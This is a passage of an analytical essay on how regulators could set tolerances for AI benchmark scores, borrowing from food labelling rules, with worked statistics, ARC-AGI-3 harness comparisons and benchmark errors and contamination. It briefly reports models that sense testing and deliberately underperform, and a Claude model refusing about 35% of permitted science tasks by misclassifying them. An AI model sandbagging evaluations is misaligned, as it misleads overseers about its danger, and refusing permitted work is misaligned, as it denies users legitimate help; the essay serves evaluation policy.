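The rule also sets different limits for the same result, depending on how it is stated. A developer can declare that a model gets 98% of answers right or that it gets 2% wrong. With a floor of 80% of the declared value, the 98% could fall to 78.4%, which means 21.6% wrong answers. With a ceiling of 120%, the 2% could rise only to 2.4%. The first limit allows nine times as many errors as the second, so developers would always declare the success rate. Food labels don't have this problem, because manufacturers declare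 the amount of each nutrient and not the remainder.

The 2.4% ceiling has the opposite fault, since it is too strict for most tests to enforce. The number of test items that a check needs depends on the declared rate p₀, the wrong rate p₁ that the check should catch, and the two risks:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a producer's risk of 5% in a one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645. For a consumer's risk of 20%, which means catching the wrong rate 80% of the time, z₂ is 0.842. With a declared failure rate of 2% and a true rate of 2.4%, the calculation is:

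n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.153) / 0.004]² ≈ 8,060

A checker with 8,060 items would expect 161 failures from an honest developer's model and 193 from a model at the ceiling. The declaration would be rejected at about 182 failures.

It takes far fewer items to catch a true score of 85% behind a declared 90%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

The declaration would fail if the model scored below 86.9%.

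Both results require fresh, independent items, and few current benchmarks are large enough. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes an index of nine benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists between 40 and 3,000 tasks for each, and only three have more than 250. Attempting each of 40 tasks five times gives 200 results, but not 200 independent ones. Even with 3,000 questions, a checker could reliably detect a true failure rate of 2.7% when the declared rate is 2%, but not one of 2.4%.

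### The developer's own sampling error

These calculations treat the declared value as exact. But if the developer got its 90% from 198 questions, that figure has a standard error of 2.1 points as a measure of general ability. If the checker had to allow for this error too, it could detect only a shortfall of 5.3 points or more at the same two risks, however many new questions it wrote, so a true ability of 85% would be too close to the declared score to detect.

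Food producers bear this risk themselves. The FDA recommends that they choose a label value that the next sample will probably support, and a developer could do the same. After scoring 90% on 198 questions, it can expect a later test on 252 fresh ones to give at least this score 95% of the time:

90 − 1.645 × 100 × √(0.09/198 + 0.09/252) = 85.3

The highest declared value that would pass a check with a result of 85.3% is 88.6%, so a cautious developer would print 88%. To print a figure closer to 90%, it could first test the model on more questions.

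Repeating the original questions is a cheaper check if the only doubt is whether the developer reported its result correctly. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.4 points and each side averages 16 runs, the checker can catch an overstatement of 1.2 points at the same risks. This check would have been a much better test of the seven developers than Epoch's, but it would not show whether the model does as well on other questions.

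### A rule based on errors

A tolerance for AI scores should be based on errors, so that "98% right" and "2% wrong" are treated the same. But a limit set only as a percentage of the declared errors becomes too loose when errors are common. For example, allowing 50% more errors than declared would let a model with a declared score of 50% actually score 25%, which is what random guessing gives on a test with four options. The EU solved a similar problem for sugar by using a percentage for mid-range amounts and a fixed number of grams for large ones.

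Under one possible rule for scores, an error rate is unacceptable if it reaches 1.5 times the declared rate or 5 percentage points above it, whichever is lower. The two limits are equal at a declared error rate of 10%, so the threshold doesn't jump when the rule switches from one to the other. The factor of 1.5 and the 5 points are policy choices, and a regulator could pick others. Once it has chosen them, along with the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, it can calculate the number of items and the tolerance. The table uses a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%.

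| Declared value | Unacceptable value | Fresh items needed | Check fails beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50% | 45% | 620 | 46.7% |
| Score of 90% | 85% | 250 | 86.9% |
| Failure rate of 4.2% | 6.3% | 650 | 5.5% |
| Score of 98%, or failure rate of 2% | 97%, or 3% | 1,400 | 97.4%, or 2.6% |
| Failure rate of 0.5% | 0.75% | 5,700 | 0.65% |

The tolerance is the difference between the first column and the last. For a score of 90% it is 3.1 points, and for a failure rate of 2% it is 0.6 points. A model whose true value lies between the declared and unacceptable values may pass or fail by chance. The third row shows Astra's hallucination rate. A checker would need about 650 independent cases to test it.

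Very low failure rates still take many test items to check. A regulator could allow a wider ratio for them, as the EU does for small amounts of sugar. If the regulator treated only a doubling from 0.5% to 1% as unacceptable, about 1,600 items would be enough.

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar division of labour in *Bounding the Black Box*. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and anyone can repeat the test against the same public limit. Because the limit is set first, a tester cannot adjust it after seeing the result.

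Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. No one could verify that rate by counting failures, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without one. Aviation relies instead on documented checks throughout software development. Levy and Perl's own method needs fewer tests because it assumes that a network's confidence scores follow a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical transformation. They acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold.

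Two further problems would make honest developers fail more often than the stated risk suggests. If a launch page has 20 independent figures and each check has a producer's risk of 5%, the chance that at least one correct figure fails is 64%. A regulator would have to judge each figure separately or lower the risk for each. Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If an AI grader wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, a true failure rate of 2% will appear as almost 3%, the unacceptable value. The checker would have to measure the grader's error rate and correct for it.

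### Floors, ceilings and dangerous capabilities

In food law, the direction of the limit depends on which error harms people. AI figures fall into three classes on the same principle.

| Class | Example | Harmful error | Limit | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised ability | Share of coding tasks solved | Stated too high | Floor | 5% | 20% |
| Failure rate | Share of answers with false claims | Stated too low | Ceiling | 10% | 10% |
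| Dangerous capability | Share of working attacks written | Stated too low | Ceiling | 20% | 5% |

The risks in the table are suggestions. The usual pairing of 5% and 20% protects the developer better than the public, which is acceptable for an advertisement, but for safety the public should have the stronger protection. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on factory quality control, puts the cost of wrongly accepting a bad process at 20 or more times the cost of wrongly rejecting a good one for safety-critical parts, and often at 5 to 10 times for consumer products.

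Shifting the risks requires only slightly more test items. For a declared failure rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, risks of 10% each require about 1,600 items, compared with 1,400 before. A producer's risk of 20% means that one honest developer in five fails, so the first failure should lead to a second test, not a penalty. If a declaration had to fail two independent tests before a penalty, an honest developer would be penalized 4% of the time, and the developer of a model at the unacceptable rate 90% of the time.

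For dangerous capabilities, the model's success rate takes the place of the error rate. A developer that declares a 10% success rate on a set of attacks would be out of compliance if the true rate was 15%. Checking this at the risks in the table takes about 280 independent tasks. OpenAI's ExploitBench tests models on 20 vulnerabilities. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks and the ordinary risks of 5% and 20%, a checker could reliably catch the understatement only if the true success rate was at least about 31%.

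A declared zero needs its own rule, as it does for trans fat in Canada. If a model fails 20 out of 20 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 2% would take 149 failures in a row. Developers who declare that a model cannot do something should therefore also state the number of attempts.

A low measured value also proves less for a dangerous capability than it would for salt. If a checker finds more of the capability than the developer declared, the declaration is wrong, but if it finds less, it may have tested the model badly. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform to seem less dangerous. The developer's and the checker's figures could then both be too low and still agree, which no tolerance would reveal.

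Some scores belong to two classes because they measure both a benefit and a danger. A report by JPMorganChase describes the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software vulnerabilities as both a significant advance in software assurance and a cyber capability that could put civilian systems at risk. A company that sells security tools wants a high score, while one trying to avoid restrictions wants a low one. The tolerance for such a score therefore needs both a floor and a ceiling, since a floor alone would let the developer understate the danger and a ceiling alone would let it exaggerate the benefit.

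A regulator could apply both limits to the same score. That would take somewhat more testing, because the regulator would have to split the producer's risk between the two sides. For a declared score of 90%, catching a true 85% would require about 320 items, up from 250. Developers have less reason than Canada's food manufacturers to object to a two-sided range, since they can make their measurements more precise by running more tests.

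But the customer and the regulator may need different numbers. A customer wants to know how often the model succeeds on the first attempt, or whether it succeeds every time. A regulator may need to know how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, a coding agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. For a cyber benchmark, a developer could declare the single-attempt rate with a floor and the best-of-five rate with a ceiling.

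## How the test setup changes a model's score

A tolerance set to cover random noise is useful only if the developer and the checker run the same test. They often use different harnesses, settings and graders. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's official scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%.

### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to find out what its moves do, work out the goal and then reach it. A model that wins inefficiently loses points, because the ARC Prize Foundation compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the median among the people who completed that level.

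The table shows the results from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on the day of Astra's launch. The foundation ran the model with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, using games it does not release to the public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
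| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the two harnesses therefore varies from 36 to 81 points, so a fixed correction can't convert one kind of score into the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

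The adapter, which produced the better scores, also cost less at every effort level. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter used about half as many tokens as the other harness and took little more than a quarter of the time.

In the standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the 17.5% at low effort may come from one unusually bad run. It may also be a real effect of the setting, and only repeated runs could show which. The foundation's testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which all twelve of these runs exceeded. Enforcing that cap would probably have lowered the scores.

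### What the second harness did

OpenAI had described a similar effect five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, the company investigated and found two causes of the low score in the harness that ARC Prize was using.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part, including Sol's early moves.

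OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its own API and turned on two settings it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

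The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features. ARC Prize can replay every move Astra made but cannot show why Astra made it, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter keeps.

With the standard harness, Astra had to write down whatever it needed to remember. It developed a shorthand for the turn, its position on the grid, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. A score from the standard harness therefore partly measures how well a model keeps notes. This skill matters much less to a customer whose software retains the model's reasoning.

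More elaborate harnesses have raised scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Sol thus has scores of 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games.

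To get the highest of these scores, Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at the xhigh setting, then reran at the max setting every game on which it had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises a score by itself. They also reported 98.98% for Claude, but those reruns used Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the figure is not the score of either model alone. Zeng and colleagues disclose these rules, and ARC Prize has not verified either result.

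### Scores that do not belong side by side

After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so. Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 (Astra) and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 (Sol) in the same column.

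Journalists were told before the announcement that Astra scored 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.99%. The 98.6% figure matches the adapter's result at max effort, the highest setting, and 99.99% is close to its result at high effort. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched from reporting the score at max effort to reporting the best score across all effort settings.

An earlier comparison had similar problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI had used the public games, and ARC Prize takes its verified scores from unpublished ones. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation only had time to test that model on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort. The two figures can't show which model was better, because the harnesses and games differed and Opus 5 may have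 been run at too little effort. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia later enabled Opus 5 to clear every level.

The gap between harnesses is smaller for newer models, but it remains. The table combines standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the higher figures in ARC Prize's list. Fable scored 81.2% with the standard harness and 97.7% in the list, so the higher score probably came from the adapter, although the list does not attribute it to the adapter.

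| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The choice of harness reverses the order of the top two models. Fable leads by 11 points with the standard harness and trails by 2 with the adapters, although a 2-point gap between single runs could be noise. A company could advertise either model as the best using a correct score.

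### Differences outside the harness

Epoch AI has collected examples of other settings that change scores. Most of its figures are for models from 2025, so they show roughly how large such effects can be but don't predict the effect on a current model.

| What changed | Benchmark | Model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss | up to 6 points, within noise |
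| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | up to 11 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points |
| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI models | up to 3 points |
| Programming interface | tau-bench | MiniMax model | 23 points |

Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard setup. Four popular testing programs each use a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. These differences have little effect on recent reasoning models' scores on such tests. Prompts matter more when a model works as an agent, because they also include instructions for using its tools.

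In the ARC-AGI-3 results, one of the strongest models available scored at least 36 points lower with the standard harness at every effort level. This does not fit well with Epoch AI's earlier statement that harnesses mattered most for weaker models.

The programming interface is the set of commands a tester's software uses to reach the model. Many developers support a common format, originally OpenAI's, which lets a tester run many models with the same code. But some of a model's features may be unavailable through this format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported the 23-point difference in the table between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

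Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, so the tester must also choose a hosting company. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others allowed less output than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss sent to Amazon's service through a reseller arrived with the wrong reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who didn't notice would have published separate scores for three levels when the model had run at only one.

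In this experiment, Epoch AI retried technical failures up to three times and then counted any that remained as wrong answers. It normally fixes such failures before publishing a score. Its comparison of hosts therefore measures the reliability of the service as well as the model's knowledge. A host's customers would experience both, but someone checking the developer's figure needs to separate them. Hosts also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Such faults are thus most likely just after a launch, when people most want to check the developer's scores.

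Sometimes a tester cannot run every task. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of difficulties with the software environment. If a model solved 70% of the remaining 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. Leaving out problems could therefore change a score by as much as a tolerance of a few points would allow, even before counting variation between runs.

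Scores can also differ because some benchmarks use a second model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the second model grades the answers. On tau-bench, it plays the customer, so changing it changes the task. Epoch AI says the choice of this second model can have a sizeable effect but gives no figure.

Safeguards can change which model completes a task. According to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. It had misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and it handed those tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The evaluators therefore reported two comparisons, one for the tasks Fable completed alone and one that included the tasks Opus helped with.

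Both comparisons are useful, but neither gives a score for Fable alone on all the tasks. The tasks it completed alone are a selected group that may be easier or harder than the rest. The combined figure is closer to what a customer gets. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels a later model's score of 65 with both its effort level and its fallback setting, so readers at least know which product the figure describes.

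### The case for one official harness

A regulator could remove many of these differences by naming one harness for each benchmark, as the food code of Australia and New Zealand once named a method for dietary fibre. Two testers using the same harness and settings should then get scores that differ only by noise.

ARC Prize originally used only its standard harness, because it wanted to measure a model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who had built software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, with a harness written by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% depended on knowledge of one game built into the harness, so it would not have helped a buyer with any other task.

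A standard harness can also separate models better. Scores for the three models in the earlier table span 31 points with the standard harness but less than 3 with the adapters, where all three score near the maximum.

OpenAI objects that a generic harness can switch off features a model needs. It trains and deploys its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards that reasoning measures them in a way that few customers use them. The company recommends relying on tests that use its settings. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Sol's improvement from 13.3% to 38.3% with two general-purpose settings supports the advice.

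Using the same harness for every model can also put some at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If so, the nominally equal conditions put Sol at a disadvantage. Older methods of measuring fibre similarly disadvantage producers who use short-chain fibre.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by distinguishing two kinds of harness. He rules out software written for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer of the interface. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize announced that it would report both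 kinds of result from then on.

That solution reflects a difference between fibre and model scores. A person who eats a cereal bar gets all of its fibre, including any that the laboratory missed, but the performance a customer gets from a model depends on the customer's own software. Results may be closer to the standard harness's if that software discards the reasoning after each step, and closer to the adapter's if it uses the provider's features, so neither score is the true one for every customer.

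An EU rule lets producers declare nutrition values for the prepared food if their preparation instructions are detailed enough. The Provider Adapter meets a similar condition, since it uses documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code. A score from a secret harness would not meet that condition, because outsiders could not repeat the test.

An official harness would also need replacing much more often than a laboratory method. The fibre method that a group of chemists adapted in 1992 was still in use decades later. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and was already reporting results from a second harness in September. If a regulator wrote one harness into law, the harness might reflect an obsolete way of using models before the rule took effect. The regulator could avoid this by requiring a named and dated version and letting a technical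 body update it.

### Equal elicitation and strong elicitation

A customer choosing between two models needs equal elicitation. If one model gets a better harness, a larger budget or more attempts, the customer learns little about which model is better. Moderately weak elicitation does less harm here if it lowers both scores by a similar amount. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this condition is hard to meet, since the standard harness lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 17 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by about 48.

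A tester can equalize elicitation either by giving every model identical software or by giving every developer the same budget and letting each use its own product's features. The second approach compares complete products, including the work of each company's engineers. Most customers probably want that comparison, but a researcher who wants to compare the models themselves would prefer identical software.

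In a safety test, by contrast, a regulator who asks whether a model can help someone attack a power grid needs to know roughly how much help a capable attacker could get from it. The attacker won't stick to a standard harness, so a test with weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. That error is just as dangerous if the test underestimates a second model in the same way.

Suppose a regulator restricts models that score above 50% on a test of dangerous abilities, and harnesses affect that test as much as they affected Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A tester using the standard harness at medium effort would measure 38.6%, so the model would not be restricted. An attacker could get 98.4% at the same effort level by switching on the provider's own features, which would take no special skill.

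A test setup is less likely to overstate a model's ability than to understate it. Unless the test is faulty or the model finds a way to cheat, a good harness cannot elicit an ability that the model and its tools lack. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents in general. It considers a common harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but says that finding the limits of what they can do requires leading products such as Claude Code.

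Strong elicitation has no natural end point. A tester using OpenAI's recommended settings for Sol would have reported 38.3% as the best available result, but Schema raised the score to 95.35% without changing the model. Schema reports results only for public games, which people can study while they design a harness, so its figure might not carry over to unfamiliar games. Even so, a regulator would be unwise to treat the result of a few days' testing as a maximum. It could leave room for better harnesses by setting its threshold below the level it considers dangerous.

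The ban on benchmark-specific harnesses also makes less sense for safety tests. When testers compare models, a harness with built-in knowledge of the task gives one model an unfair advantage. But a real attacker may spend weeks writing software for a single target and use the model for only part of the work. Testers could build a similar harness to measure how much damage a person and a model could do together. They would also have to measure what the person could do with the same harness and a weaker model, or they might attribute the programmer's skill to the model.

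A refused task is a failed task for an ordinary customer, so the score should count refusals as failures. But an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards can still use the model's underlying ability. A safety test should therefore report one result with the safeguards and one without them.

### Declaring the score and its conditions together

Hardly any published scores come with enough information for someone else to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record included the temperature and maximum output length and, for agents, also the harness, the test plan and the limits on the test.

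At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, the test plan and the limits were missing in every case. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Some developers may have published their settings somewhere the database does not cover, so these figures describe only what a reader can easily find.

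The researchers also looked at 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of the differences may be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks. The 181 cases are also not typical, because 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one organisation. Still, the result shows that a disagreement between two testers proves little when most of the test settings are missing.

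Evaluation Cards show readers such gaps without giving a grade or setting a pass mark. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes an older, shorter format in which the developer states the ability under test, the metric and two scores for each benchmark. One is the zero-shot score, for which the model sees only the question. The other comes from any other form of prompting, such as giving the model several worked examples first. Readers can compare all models on the zero-shot score, and the second score can show each model at its best.

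The format is easy to understand, but existing data are rarely complete enough to fill it. None of the ten rows in Dhar and colleagues' sample card for the open model OLMo 2 contains both scores. The model scored 85.1 on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, but the zero-shot column is empty. Zero-shot prompting is also too narrow a standard for agents, because it does not specify what information the harness retains or which tools it provides.

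A declaration for agents could keep the two columns and add the missing conditions. Applied to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, it would look like this:

| | Standard figure | Best-effort figure |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Tasks | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set |
| Harness | Standard; model keeps its own notes | Provider Adapter; retained reasoning and compaction |
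| Reasoning effort | max | high |
| Selection | best of six effort levels | best of six effort levels |
| Runs per level | one | one |
| Cost at retail prices | $26,098 | $18,817 |

A complete declaration would also need the exact versions of the model and the harness. For other benchmarks, it would also need the grader, the treatment of refusals and, for open models, the host. The best-effort column should record what else the testers tried and how long they spent, because a score of 99.9% on the first attempt is a different kind of evidence from the same score after fifty different harnesses. For a dangerous ability, the developer could give the checker the details of the strongest harness in confidence, since publishing them might help attackers.

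The tolerance would apply separately within each column. A checker who reruns the standard test at max effort and gets 61% would ask whether noise could explain the difference from 62.7%. A result of 98.6% with the adapter would not show that the standard figure is wrong. A single tolerance covering both harnesses would need to be at least 37 points wide, which would let a developer declare 99.9% for a model that scored 63% under the same conditions.

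Small departures from the declared test conditions can change a score by as much as a sensible tolerance allows. Under the rule suggested earlier for benchmark scores, the unacceptable value for a declared 62.7% would be 57.7%. Astra scored 59.3% at the next effort level down and 54.8% at the one after that. A checker who accidentally used high effort instead of max could therefore reject an honestly reported score.

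Developers might leave out test conditions to make their scores harder to dispute. A regulator could remove that advantage by letting the checker choose any reasonable value for a missing setting and still holding the developer to the declared score. American food law is similarly strict about added sugars, treating a food as misbranded if the required records are missing.

Even when the test conditions are fully reported, someone has to measure how much scores vary between runs before a regulator can set a tolerance. ARC Prize's single runs can't show that variation. Ten repeats of Astra's standard test at max effort would cost about $261,000 at retail prices, and ten with the adapter at high effort would cost about $188,000. The developer could run the repeats more cheaply on its own hardware and declare the spread along with the score. The checker would then need only enough runs to confirm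 the declared spread.

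## Faulty tests, leaked questions and models that change

A checker can reproduce a developer's score exactly, under the same test conditions, and the score can still be misleading. The benchmark's answer key may be wrong, or the model may have been trained on the answers or scored points without doing the task. By the time anyone checks, the developer may also be selling a different model under the same name.

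### Errors in the benchmark

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has its hardest problems in Tier 4 and the rest in Tiers 1–3. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark after mathematicians had reviewed every problem and a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Eighteen months later, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, after a human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

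| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The benchmark's growth after 2024 can't explain much of the difference between the two error rates, although it does mean they cover different sets of problems. A version from November 2024 had 180 problems. If only 5% of those were wrong, about 80% of the 170 added later would have to be wrong too. It is more likely that the first reviewers missed most of the errors.

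Every model scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI had reported a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tier 4. The model scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4 in Epoch's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

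The correction can't account for the whole rise. Epoch keeps all but two Tier 4 problems private, so the earlier score of 35.4% was 17 of 48 and the later 75% is about 31 of 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved all 12 afterwards, it would have solved only 29. The rest must come from different settings or from chance.

Anyone who repeated the old test with OpenAI's settings would also have got about 35%, because both sides would have used the same wrong answers. No tolerance would have exposed the fault. The rankings hardly changed, so the fault mattered little to a customer choosing between models. But a regulator who restricted every model above 50%, based on the old scores, would have left GPT-5.5 unrestricted.

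Even if only 1 in 20 problems is faulty, as originally estimated, a perfect model may lose 5 points, which is the entire gap between the declared and unacceptable values in the rule suggested earlier. A developer should therefore declare which version of the benchmark it used, and scores from the old version should no longer be valid after a major correction.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how to handle smaller corrections. In January 2026, Epoch found faults affecting two problems. One was in the grading software, so Epoch regraded the answers it had stored. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. It then gave the benchmark a new version number. This takes much less effort than a full retest, but it works only if testers keep the models' answers.

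Epoch also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had been giving the same 12-digit answer, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one Epoch had intended. Models are very unlikely to give the same 12-digit number by chance, so benchmark owners could recheck any problem on which several models give the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key. Models can also share a mistake, however, so a match doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

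Faulty grading affects software benchmarks too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those. Most often, the automated tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

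The 59.4% overstates the benchmark's overall error rate because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Baack and colleagues found that developers describe the same benchmark as testing different abilities, and that many tests of broad knowledge or reasoning consist mostly of science and mathematics. A declaration should therefore describe the tasks themselves, just as a food label names a nutrient without making a general promise of health.

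### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark questions or answers. It is like a bakery knowing in advance which twelve packages the inspector will take.

OpenAI noticed contamination in GPT-5.2 when the model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the software version that had introduced it.

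OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for such hints.

This kind of questioning can prove that a model has seen a task, but not how many points the model gained from having seen it. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, although GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

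A tolerance is unsuitable for contamination because contamination raises scores by an unknown amount, in the developer's favour, and a second run on the same questions reproduces the error. If there is good evidence that a model trained on a substantial part of a benchmark, its score is no longer a valid measure of ability.

Private questions help as long as they stay private. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Testing also exposes questions, because the tester has to send them to whichever company runs the model. For data security, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a host other than the developer. That host's service failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full 290,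 which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

The answer to a question may also be available online even if the question was never published. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI says testers must also keep updating a list of blocked sites, because models with web access may find a copy of the benchmark itself.

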